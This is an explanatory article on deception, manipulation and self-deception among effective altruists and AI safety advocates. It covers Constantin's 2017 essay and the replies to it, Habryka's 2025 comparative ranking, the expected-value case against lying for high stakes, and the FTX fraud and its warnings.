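# Machiavellian behaviour and self-deception in groups concerned with existential risk

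## What the worry is and how common insiders think the problem is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Over roughly the past twenty years, overlapping communities have grown up around reducing these risks, with their own charities, forums, funders and careers advice.

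Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began in academic philosophy, with arguments by Peter Singer and Toby Ord that people have a duty to help the poor in developing countries, and later became a main funder of work on existential risk. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well whose members worried about AI from the start. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, advocates, funders and company staff who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Many people belong to all three. Some of them work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Insiders disagree about whether those employees are part of the AI safety community.

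The AI safety community has largely trained, funded and published its own people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until recently most academics dismissed the community as fringe. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, told the publication that their suspicion was like what people feel toward someone recruiting for a religion.

People who believe that they are preventing a catastrophe have strong reasons to want money and influence and to win arguments. *EA Has A Lying Problem* (Sarah Constantin, 2017) illustrates the worry with an idealised case, a person who judges every act only by its consequences and magically knows how to bring about the best ones. This person might plausibly gather as much power and money as possible now in order to do more good later. An onlooker could not tell them from someone who wants power for its own sake, and any lie they told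 along the way would seem justified by the later good.

Naive consequentialism means choosing actions by their estimated direct results while neglecting both indirect harms, such as lost trust, and errors in one's own estimates.

### The conduct at issue

The charge covers several kinds of conduct, and people arguing about it often misunderstand each other because one means lying and the other means something milder.

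Constantin's clearest case of outright lying was Intentional Insights, an outreach group that presented itself as part of effective altruism (EA). She reported that it paid for likes and positive comments and falsely claimed affiliations with other EA organisations. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in the movement, repudiated the group.

A misleading true statement is harder to catch than a false one. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, wrote on its website that the evidence on handing out leaflets was "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". Ben Hoffman observed in *Between honesty and perjury* that a reader might well conclude that the evidence was strong, though the organisation admitted elsewhere that it was extremely weak. Constantin described two of the studies. In the first, one of the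 486 students who saw a pro-vegetarian leaflet went vegetarian. In the second, a controlled study that Animal Charity Evaluators ran itself, students who got leaflets ate no less meat and other animal products than students who did not. The sentence on the website could still be true if the evidence for every other method was as bad or worse. *Deep Honesty* (Aletheophile, 2024) uses the term "shallow honesty" for the general habit of avoiding false statements but choosing which true things to say for their effect.

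People can also mislead by keeping quiet. In 2023 critics within the AI safety community accused colleagues of publicly asking for milder AI policy than they privately thought necessary. Opinion is more divided on withholding views than on lying. Reducing Suffering's *Why honesty is a good policy* holds that an outright lie for an altruistic cause is almost never wise, but treats the question of how much a campaigner may omit as less clear-cut.

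Manipulating an individual means influencing their beliefs or feelings in ways that bypass their judgement. One long-standing participant remembers people at Leverage Research, a research group with ties to these communities, talking as if they made plans to change what others believed, though the participant never attended a meeting where such plans were discussed.

Self-deception differs from the other behaviours because the person deceived is the speaker. It means coming to believe something, or avoiding testing it, because the belief is useful or comfortable rather than because the evidence supports it. An ordinary example is a fundraiser who notices that a claim moves donors and then stops asking whether it is true. A related habit is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding information that would make a preferred act harder to justify. Another is deference, which means adopting a belief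 because trusted people hold it, without checking their reasons. Deference is often sensible, but it becomes a problem when everyone defers and nobody has checked those reasons.

Machiavellian behaviour here means calculated deception or manipulation of others in pursuit of a goal, selfish or not. Machiavellianism is a personality trait, the disposition to behave this way, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. One often occurs without the other. A scrupulous person who has never manipulated anyone may deceive a journalist once, after deciding that the stakes demand it, and would still score low on the questionnaire. If most of the trouble comes from a few people high in the trait, a group should get better at spotting them and keeping them away from power. That would do little about decent people who have talked themselves into Machiavellian behaviour, or who feel entitled to a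 lapse because of the good they have already done (a proposed effect that psychologists call moral licensing).

### Constantin's essay and the replies

Constantin published her essay in January 2017. She had friends in effective altruism's target audience of young, idealistic people close to Silicon Valley, but she had never been close to the movement's organisations. Most of her evidence was a handful of comments that prominent members had made on forums and Facebook.

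Two of the cases concerned Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge at least ten per cent of their income to effective charities until they retire. Ben Todd, then chief executive of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had responded to criticism of the pledge by suggesting that critics show their posts to the organisation they are criticising before publishing. He also wrote that replying in public might bring only slight benefits, since it did not directly help growth or fundraising. Constantin took this to mean that the movement preferred growing to checking its direction. Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, had written that people should read the pledge in whichever way produces the best outcome, and compared it to marriage vows, which people make sincerely and sometimes abandon. She read that as permission to make a lifelong promise lightly.

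Her deeper argument was that exaggeration can create a bubble. If people exaggerate the merits of a cause so that others will join, and the newcomers exaggerate them further, support can grow without limit even if the cause does no good. Lying for the greater good works equally well whether a movement does good or only claims to.

The replies weakened the essay considerably, as Constantin partly acknowledged. In *Response to Criticism*, published a few days later, Constantin (2017) conceded that none of the comments she had quoted was a lie. She described them as defences of dishonest behaviour, except for Todd's, which she had taken to show a bias against open debate. She admitted exaggerating for effect and putting words in Todd's mouth. Todd had answered that 80,000 Hours published what it believed even when that made it look bad, including its belief in the importance of risks from AI,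 and that it kept a public list of its mistakes. He said that contacting an organisation first was a way to check facts, not a request for permission. Constantin did not withdraw her criticism of Wiblin. Some commenters thought he would excuse breaking a promise only in extreme cases. She replied that someone who tells others not to hesitate over a lifelong pledge, because they can always drop it, does not treat it as much of a commitment.

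Constantin also granted that she and her friends had picked the quotations because they looked unusually bad, so they were not a representative sample of the movement. But several people commenting on her essay defended trading honesty against results. Holly Elmore asked readers to suppose that winning pledges from easily persuaded people saved more lives than a gentler approach would, and then asked how many lives the extra respect was worth. Gleb Tsipursky, who had led Intentional Insights, wrote that people who refuse to lie should not pretend to care about doing the most good. The movement had already disowned Tsipursky, but Elmore was, in Constantin's words, "a respected member of the community". Arguing for a position in a comment thread falls short of lying to a donor, but the comments do show that the position had open defenders in 2017.

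Hoffman, a friend of Constantin's who had once worked for an EA organisation, tried to keep what was sound in the charge and make it more exact. He distinguished two standards of honesty. The first, factual accuracy, requires a speaker's sentences to be literally true. That is enough in a courtroom, where an opponent has both the motive and the chance to supply whatever the speaker left out. The second is intent to inform, which includes sharing evidence that hurts the speaker's own case, and listeners depend on it when no opponent is present. Todd had proposed that critics meet a higher standard than supporters. Hoffman argued that such a rule weakens the opposition, so an organisation that asks for it owes its audience unusual candour in return. Yet Todd also excused organisations from answering criticism that did not help them grow. Hoffman did not think this made Todd a liar, and said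 he believed Todd was sincere. His complaint was about norms, so it holds even if nobody Constantin quoted had lied.

Other readers disagreed about the essay's tone and substance. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with her main points but thought the essay lacked the cooperative spirit it asked for. Someone who replied at length on the Effective Altruism Forum was much harsher about her conduct but defended the movement. This commenter valued candour above almost everything else, noted that other people, often within the movement, had challenged each of her examples at the time, and judged that effective altruism did better on honesty than virtually any other group that came to mind. Five years later, Young (2022), in *EA has a lying problem [Link Post]* still disliked the title but ranked the essay among the best three or so criticisms of the movement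 he had read. Under Young's link post, someone argued that movements like this one mostly die by being picked apart from the inside, and that keeping it alive "might be worth some compromises".

Her cases came from charity pledges and animal advocacy, so they are only indirectly relevant to existential risk. They still matter here because some of the same organisations steer people towards work on it, as Todd's remark about AI suggests.

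### The November 2025 exchange

By late 2025 the AI safety community had rich opponents. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, says that Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC (an American campaign group that may raise and spend without limit), launched that August with money from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its purpose was to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. In November a LessWrong user called GradientDissenter praised the AI safety community's integrity and honour, and said that as long as it kept to those standards, membership would be a source of pride whatever the super PACs said.

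Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the community did not have particularly much of either quality and should not claim them. Another participant then asked him to rank the community against nine other groups: the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, mainstream political parties, mainstream political movements, a typical university department, elite opinion writers, a typical startup, a typical large bureaucracy or corporation, a typical religion, and the US military.

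Habryka's best guess was that a person is more likely to meet active deception when dealing with the AI safety community than with almost any other group on the list. He ranked the groups by the level of paranoia appropriate when dealing with each, and put the community "below AGI companies and the US military, and above all the other ones". He was saying that the AI companies and the military call for more wariness than the community does, and that the other seven groups, which include universities and churches, call for less. His later remarks fit this reading. Taking the two sides of American politics separately, he would put the current right above the community and the left below it. He placed the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that he evidently trusts, "very low".

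Other participants found this hard to believe. One objected that politicians lie all the time and that religions exist partly to spread false claims. Habryka granted much of this but said it missed his point. In his experience, most religions put little pressure on any individual, and most political and corporate messaging is half-hearted. He thinks the AI safety community differs because its members are both competent and agentic, meaning ready to make a plan and carry it out. They work out how to change what other people believe, and they do it well. Broad sympathy for something like naive consequentialism then lets them use that ability to deceive people. He developed the measure in *Paranoia*, an essay on why suspicion becomes more useful as the number of competent adversaries around a person grows.

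So his claim is mostly about danger and only partly about how often people deceive. His original sentence combined the chances that you are deceived, that someone plots to mislead you, and that someone heavily pressures you to believe something false or self-serving. The last two chances could still be high in a community whose members told fewer falsehoods than politicians do. This makes his view more plausible than it first sounds, but also much harder to check.

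A participant with ten years' involvement said they had never seen the kind of planning that Habryka described as routine. They worked for an organisation that explains the AI situation to the public and to policymakers. It plans its messages carefully and runs many test sessions with volunteers to see what confuses them, but it also holds itself to saying what it believes, including its uncertainties. The participant said they would discuss awkward experimental results with anyone who asked, though they would not normally open with them. Habryka answered that the planning was roughly what he had in mind, but that most people drop the commitment to saying what they believe. They therefore disagree about what share of people doing strategic communication drop that commitment, and neither had a figure for it.

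Habryka suggested that his opponent had avoided the worst places but must at least know of two, Leverage Research and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder gave heavily to effective altruism before a US jury convicted him of fraud. His opponent replied that people regard both as extreme cases, and that two outliers cannot show that a practice is routine. Habryka agreed that he had not shown that they were representative.

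He did describe a milder pattern, which he thinks is common. A funder sets a standard in good faith, applicants shape themselves to meet it in largely good faith, and the result is a good deal of deception. He believes this happened when FTX was handing out money and still happens around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, where he sees bad research and people getting themselves into difficult positions. The claim about FTX has a little independent support. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, an insider recalls people in those years remarking that anyone could get free money by professing to care about the right causes. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns people drawn in by the money, not those who were already there.

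The two sides were also counting different people. Habryka estimated that about half of the AI safety community works for AI companies, and accused his opponents of leaving those employees out when praising the community but using a broader definition at other times. Excluding them could change the answer considerably, because he ranked the companies as calling for more wariness than the community. If the companies' safety staff resemble their employers, the other half of the community should look better than the average he gave. Including them has a problem too, because safety staff do not control what their employers do. They may have had no say in their company's responsible scaling policy, its published commitment to tie further AI development to specified safety measures, and little freedom to criticise it afterwards.

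Non-disparagement agreements can limit that freedom. In an earlier dispute, Habryka, in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, accused Anthropic of having staff sign such agreements and forbidding them to reveal that the agreements existed. A former employee confirmed having signed one. Anthropic replied that it was not denying that it had offered such agreements, and that everyone who had signed one was now free to say so. An employee under such an agreement withholds beliefs without choosing to deceive anyone, so a count of dishonest individuals would miss it.

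One commenter accepted Habryka's general picture but thought he underrated self-deception. The commenter wrote that some people plan to mislead, but that more people notice certain claims are useful, then question them less and end up believing them. Habryka agreed that this happens a lot. He thinks it is at least as common everywhere else, and that deliberate deception is what distinguishes this community. He also insisted that people in it vary enormously, so he advised newcomers to keep their guard up without assuming the worst of everyone they met.

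Some people still argue openly that results can justify acting dishonourably. In comments on the 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, one person proposed lobbying Congress to issue subpoenas that would override the confidentiality agreements of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and expose OpenAI's internal affairs. Another objected that if METR belonged to the same community, this would be a highly dishonest betrayal of OpenAI. The reply was that honour matters, but not enough to outweigh something plausibly necessary to save the world.

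### What it would take to measure the problem

Habryka's ranking is one well-placed person's judgement. Because he runs the main forum, he probably hears about more misconduct than most members do, which gives him more evidence but also a sample skewed towards misconduct. If he is right that honest people keep to honest company, the ten-year participant's sample is skewed the other way. The long 2017 reply covers much the same circles and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Habryka's.

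*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts about how things might go wrong, what to do about it and how the field has done so far. It does not measure honesty, and 17 interviews would be too few to estimate how common deception is.

A useful study would have to decide in advance whether to include company staff and which kinds of conduct to count. It would also need the same measurements from comparison groups, since Habryka's claim is comparative. To measure outright lies and misleading statements, researchers could draw a random sample of public claims from AI safety organisations, universities and political campaigns, and have outsiders check each claim against what the people making it knew at the time. The sample must be random because scandals can overstate or understate how much a group deceives. A group that publishes its mistakes and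 argues in public will look worse than one that does neither, and skilled deceivers leave the least evidence.

People could also report on their own conduct, if the survey protected them. In one standard method, each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that a particular respondent did the thing, but the rate can be estimated from the total. If *y* is the share who answer "yes" and *p* is the share who really did it, then *y* = ½ + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1. For example, if 60 per cent answer "yes" when asked whether they have knowingly misled a funder or official in the past year, the estimate is 20 per cent. In a community of this size the margin of error would be wide, because the coin determines about half the answers.

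Such a survey would reveal only what people know about themselves. Detecting self-deception requires a different test, such as whether someone's forecasts are repeatedly wrong in the direction that suits their employer or cause.

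## The argument that high stakes justify deception

People who deceive others to prevent a catastrophe can argue that the stakes justify it. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so making it even slightly less likely is worth a great many lives. An ordinary lie does limited harm. On this reasoning, a lie that slightly reduces the risk of extinction will usually do more good than harm, and someone who cares about other people should tell it.

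The argument depends on several assumptions that its defenders tend to leave out. The liar must know whether the lie will help, and roughly by how much. There must be no honest alternative that works about as well. And the lie must not make extinction more likely in some other way, for example by ruining the reputation of the people who warn about it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a campaigner believes that exaggerating an experimental result to a government minister would lower the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. (These numbers are invented.) With 8 billion people alive, a reduction of that size would save 80,000 lives on average across many such cases. Few people would condemn a lie that really saved 80,000 lives.

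Suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that someone exposes the exaggeration. Officials would then distrust later warnings, including true ones. If that distrust raised the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, exposure would lead to an expected loss of 800,000 lives. Multiplied by the 20 per cent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 160,000 lives. On these numbers, the lie would lose 80,000 more lives than it saves.

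More generally, let *b* be the expected benefit of the lie, *h* the harm if it is exposed, and *p* the probability of exposure. The lie is worth telling only if *b* > *ph*. In the example, *h* is ten times *b*, so the break-even probability is 10 per cent. If the chance of exposure were 5 per cent, the expected net gain from lying would be 40,000 lives. But the campaigner has no good way to tell 5 per cent from 20 per cent, and nobody else is checking the guess.

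Counting future generations does not make the lie justified. If the future might hold a million times as many people as the present, then *b* and *h* both grow a million times larger and the sign stays the same. But enormous stakes do make every other kind of harm, such as a broken promise, a colleague's ruined career or a stranger's lost savings, look negligible next to *b*. A person who forgets *h* will therefore see almost no reason not to lie, and will conclude, as a naive consequentialist would, that nearly any useful lie is justified.

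Expected-value calculations can also make lying easier to justify for someone who has already lied. Suppose each lie has a 5 per cent chance of coming out, and exposure would lead to 800,000 deaths however many lies are found. The first lie adds 40,000 deaths to the expected loss. The tenth adds only about 25,000, because one of the first nine may well have destroyed the campaigner's credibility anyway. This gives a person who treats their reputation as already at risk a reason to keep lying, though the effect can disappear if exposure does more damage the more lies people find.

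### Why the first estimate is probably too high

The campaigner probably thought of several things to tell the minister and chose the one that looked best. Choosing this way tends to overestimate the value of the chosen option, even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to look best when the error in its estimate is in its favour. The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse.

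A campaigner might compare ten possible messages, none of which would save anyone. The campaigner's estimate for each is wrong by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 50,000 lives. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking message will on average appear to save about 77,000 people. Error alone would then account for almost all of the benefit in the example.

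The standard correction is to shrink the estimate towards what such actions usually achieve. Suppose that the true effects of messages like these have mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. The best guess at the true effect is then the estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ is 10,000 lives and σ is 50,000, the multiplier is 1/26, and an estimate of 80,000 lives shrinks to about 3,000. With *h* still at 800,000, any chance of exposure above roughly 0.4 per cent makes the lie a mistake. The campaigner's estimate of *h* is uncertain too, and selection biases it downwards, because the campaigner is more likely to choose a message whose dangers they have underestimated.

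The campaigner considered so far is unbiased, and one who badly wants the meeting to go well does worse. Suppose the lie would save 80,000 lives but has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, which would lose 800,000. On average, the lie would lose 80,000 lives. If the campaigner's wishes lead him to double the benefit and halve the chance of exposure, it seems to save 80,000 instead. Averaging several estimates would reduce random error but not this bias.

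Honest plans suffer from the optimiser's curse too, so a campaigner who picks the most promising honest message should also expect it to do worse than estimated. But colleagues, critics and the minister's own advisers can find fault with an honest plan before much depends on it, whereas the campaigner has to hide a deceptive plan from those same people.

The problem grows when many people separately calculate whether a lie is justified. If 20 people could each tell the same harmful lie, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the probability that at least one of them tells it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A movement could therefore suffer from many lies that most of its members would have advised against.

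### Yudkowsky's rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and was one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, wrote the rationalist community's best-known reply to this way of thinking, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He begins by arguing that humans may have evolved to think themselves morally better than the corrupt people in power, to overthrow them, and then to become corrupt in turn. No one has to plan this, because ancestors who behaved this way had more children, and taking power now looks like the right thing to do to a would-be ruler.

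If people's judgement leans towards self-interest, their belief that cheating would serve the common good is weak evidence that it would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 5 per cent of opportunities to cheat for the common good would really serve it. A person approves of cheating in 90 per cent of these cases and, because of the bias, in 60 per cent of the rest. When that person decides that cheating would be best for everyone, the chance that they are right is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.57), or about 7 per cent.

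Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to gain power even when cheating really would help the tribe. He chose this paradoxical-sounding wording deliberately. If the rule only banned cheating that *seems* beneficial, people could answer that in their case it really is.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard the rule as a basic moral truth. He discusses a thought experiment in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five others. He suggests the answer that people with human brains can never be that certain, but then calls it a dodge, because the world does sometimes force such choices on people. He would accept the sacrifice from a well-designed AI that made accurate estimates, since he thinks the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific product of human evolution. He describes his rule as consequentialist reasoning moved up one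 level.

One reader pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed this at length. Hare thought that people should mostly live by firm, simple principles, and that only a being with perfect knowledge and no bias could safely judge every act by its results. Another reader doubted that limits based on human error would happen to match existing laws and customs, and asked what happens to the rule as the stakes rise, for example when killing one person would save 500.

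That last question matters a great deal for people worried about extinction. In the numerical example, raising the stakes does not change the 7 per cent. It makes being right more valuable, but it also makes being wrong more harmful if the mistaken act could bring a catastrophe closer. The objection succeeds only where the act could prevent a catastrophe and could not help to cause one. Someone seeking power or influence over a dangerous technology is rarely in that situation.

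The evolutionary story is speculative, but the rule does not depend entirely on it. A reply in *Seq Rerun* (2012), a LessWrong post that reopened discussion of the essay, compared a tribe whose members refuse to cheat for power, even when cheating would help the tribe, with one whose members cheat whenever it would help. The reply argued that the first tribe does better, which could be true simply because its members can trust each other.

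Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the liar stands to gain. It clearly applies to a director who slightly misrepresents the facts to win a grant for their own organisation. It applies less strongly to an official who would lose their job for lying and gain nothing, although that official might still want to be a hero.

### Karnofsky's warning

In September 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, raised a different problem in an essay titled *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Someone who tries to maximise one thing will sacrifice anything it leaves out. Karnofsky thought maximising was a terrible idea unless people are sure they have chosen the right thing to maximise, and nobody in effective altruism can be sure of that. He was somewhat reassured that most of the people involved had mixed values, like everyone else, and behaved more moderately than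 they wrote.

A thought experiment from earlier that year illustrates this worry. The economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried, who was then running FTX, whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything, and whether he would keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, with a caveat about whether the new worlds were really separate. When Cowen objected that he would surely end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with something enormously valuable.

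The expected number of Earths after *n* rounds is 1.02ⁿ, so every further round looks like an improvement. After ten rounds the average is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Yudkowsky's argument does not help here, because Cowen stated the odds and nobody has to estimate them. Karnofsky's does, because the mistake, if it is one, is to maximise the average and ignore everything else, such as whether anybody will be left.

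After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky wrote that he would keep most of the essay but make the part about avoiding the pitfalls less reassuring. He did not know how to stop effective altruism from attracting and encouraging dangerous maximisers. He thought the most promising approach was to argue on the merits against "hard-core utilitarianism". An organiser from the Berlin group replied that before the collapse people had seemed to treat this outlook as a mark of status. The organiser also said that funders had rewarded local groups for recruiting talent and money, which pushed organisers into acting like hard-core utilitarians. The organiser was giving a personal impression and disclosed that they were raising money for their own post.

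Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky rules out deception. Yudkowsky bases his rule on human failings, so it would not hold where those failings are absent, and Karnofsky recommends moderation without specifying a limit. A firmer prohibition needs a different basis, such as the view that a lie wrongs the person deceived regardless of its consequences.

Malik (2023), in *ineffective altruism*, argues that most effective altruists must already care about something besides consequences, perhaps dignity. If only consequences mattered, he writes, one could excuse Bankman-Fried because another swindler might have given less to charity, and he expects that most of the movement's supporters would reject this excuse. But a consequentialist can reject it too, because Bankman-Fried could have chosen not to commit fraud, and his conduct should be compared with that option.

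### When a lie might still be right

High enough stakes can justify a lie in principle, so an absolute ban on lying is hard to defend. If one lie were certain to prevent human extinction, almost everyone would tell it and would think badly of anyone who refused. It is harder to tell when someone is in that position.

In a more realistic case, a man who plans to release an engineered virus asks a laboratory technician which freezer holds it. The technician should send him to the wrong one. The danger is immediate and obvious, refusing to answer might not stop him, and the technician gains nothing from the lie. Any sensible outsider would also approve, so the decision doesn't depend on the technician's own possibly biased judgement, and Yudkowsky's worry mostly doesn't apply.

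Exaggerating a danger to a minister is very different from lying to an attacker. The campaigner has months to try honest persuasion, and their organisation will benefit if the lie succeeds. The minister needs accurate information to decide on behalf of other people. Outsiders also disagree about how large the danger is, so the campaigner cannot appeal to a shared judgement.

The best reply on the campaigner's behalf is that industry lobbyists exaggerate and often go unpunished, while officials discount everything they hear, including the more modest claims of an honest speaker. If exposure does little damage in such a setting, then *h* is small and the calculation may favour lying. This is a serious point, and honest campaigners should admit that they sometimes lose arguments they could have won by lying. But *h* is unlikely to be small for the AI safety community. Officials listen to its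 members largely because they seem to know the technical facts and to report them accurately. Members cannot easily replace that reputation with money or votes, though their opponents often can.

### Willingness to harm and concern for others

Psychologists have also studied what sort of person approves of harming some people to help more. In a 2011 study, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro asked people to judge dilemmas like the one with the train and gave them personality questionnaires. Those more willing to sacrifice one person for several scored higher on measures of psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and were more inclined to think life has no meaning.

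The trolley dilemmas cannot show that people who reason about the greater good tend to be manipulative. Someone might say they would push a man to his death to save five people on the track because they care a great deal about the five, or because pushing him does not bother them much.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire published by Guy Kahane and colleagues in 2018, measures two attitudes separately. The first is impartial beneficence, a willingness to make sacrifices for others regardless of how close they are, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. The second is approval of instrumental harm, such as using political oppression or torture when it would prevent something worse. In the general public, people high in impartial beneficence tended to show more empathic concern, while people who approved of instrumental harm tended to show less of it and to score higher on psychopathic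 traits.

Effective altruism recruits people by appealing to impartial beneficence, through arguments about distant strangers and future generations. Given Kahane's results, that appeal alone is no reason to expect recruits who would hurt or deceive people for the cause. But it also doesn't screen such people out, since someone who likes the language of maximising can be drawn to either part of utilitarianism. Both studies are limited evidence about lying because they show how attitudes correlate, and a person who says in a questionnaire that they would push the man in front of the train may still be honest with a donor.

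### FTX and its founder

People on every side of this argument bring up FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism. Bankman-Fried had recently become a vegan and wanted a job that would help animals. MacAskill suggested that he could do more for them by making a lot of money and donating it. *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, by Táíwò and Stein, describes this strategy, which the movement calls "earning to give", and argues that effective altruism needs to change course to avoid becoming a playground for wealthy donors.

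Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then FTX, an exchange where customers could buy and store cryptocurrency. By 2022 he was the movement's most prominent donor. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, when it could no longer pay customers who wanted their money back.

Sam Bankman-Fried told customers that their deposits were safe while he moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. The appeal judges wrote that he had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments, and had falsified business records to hide the transfers. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

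Three of Sam Bankman-Fried's closest deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, they testified that he had directed them to use customer deposits to fill holes at Alameda. One of them, Caroline Ellison, had run Alameda and had at times been his girlfriend. She told the jury in October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian. She said he thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most good. She said that being around this view had made her more willing to lie and steal over time.

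Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. He admitted making mistakes but testified that he had never stolen customers' funds. NTD's *Jailed FTX Founder Loses Appeal for Fraud Conviction, Prison Sentence* reports that his lawyers argued subordinates had made the serious errors on their own, while the prosecution used Ellison's evidence. The jury convicted him in November 2023 on all seven counts, two of fraud and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan also found that he had repeatedly committed perjury in his testimony.

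On appeal, Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that Judge Kaplan should have let him show the jury why he believed FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. The federal appeals court in Manhattan unanimously rejected this argument in June 2026. Under a Supreme Court decision from the previous year, a person commits fraud by tricking someone into handing over money with an important false statement, even if they never intend the victim to end up poorer. The judges wrote that customers became victims as soon as their money went to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". A judge has separately refused him a new trial (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

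Sam Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 to overturn his conviction and the forfeiture. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he claims in the petition that there were always more than enough assets to repay customers and that they have now been repaid with substantial interest. He objects that prosecutors could suggest large losses to the jury while the defence could not answer with evidence of repayment. The Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case. Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a pardon, and Protos reports that the White House has publicly declined.

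### The warnings

A large part of Alameda's early staff left in 2018, years before the collapse, after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, that he was dishonest and managed the firm recklessly. None of the former employees Time interviewed said they had foreseen a crime on the scale of the later fraud. MacAskill has said he knew nothing of the fraud.

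Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, quotes a different kind of warning, given by a critic inside the movement while FTX was still in business. The critic complained that the movement did not seem to recognise the conflicts of interest that came with Bankman-Fried's money, and predicted that if he became involved in an ethical or legal scandal, the movement "would inevitably be damaged as well". The warning concerned dependence on one donor and required no inside knowledge of what he was doing.

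After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky wrote that he had had some worries about Bankman-Fried and the company but had not seen them as his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either. He wished he had reasoned that someone becoming so closely associated with effective altruism needed looking into, whoever was responsible for the association. He also admitted that he had been growing less cautious in his own work, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding without caution and probably, he thought, also because of peer pressure.

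The same reasoning could discourage people from investigating a donor of this size. They would probably find nothing and might offend him, and his money was meant to save lives, so each person had a reason to wait for somebody else to do it. Journalists faced this incentive too. Vox's *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* disclosed that his family foundation had awarded a grant in August 2022 to Future Perfect, the section of Vox that covers effective altruism. Vox paused the grant-funded project after the collapse.

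Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. That clears people of a serious suspicion, but the 2018 warnings were about Bankman-Fried's character and management, and a leader could have taken them seriously without knowing of any crime. Wenar (2024), a philosopher and critic of the movement, claims that the real difference between its founders and Bankman-Fried is that Bankman-Fried now has to answer for what he did. He equates poor judgement about a donor with stealing from customers, and nothing in the public record supports that.

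The journalist Dylan Matthews blamed the movement's "deeply immature and myopic" culture for enabling Bankman-Fried and Ellison, rather than earning to give or concern for the long-term future as such. *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts some of his criticism as right and important but says he drew mistaken conclusions from it. The movement's members did not generally defend the fraud once they knew of it. On 10 November 2022, a day before the bankruptcy, someone wrote on the same forum that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable, and the post became one of the most popular about the collapse.

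### Did the ethics cause the fraud?

Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that Bankman-Fried sincerely reasoned his way into it. The view she described closely matches naive consequentialism and the answers he gave Cowen in public, before he had a trial to worry about. Kaplan's remark at sentencing also fits. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had understood that he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" on getting away with it, which in the notation used above means that he set *p* far too low.

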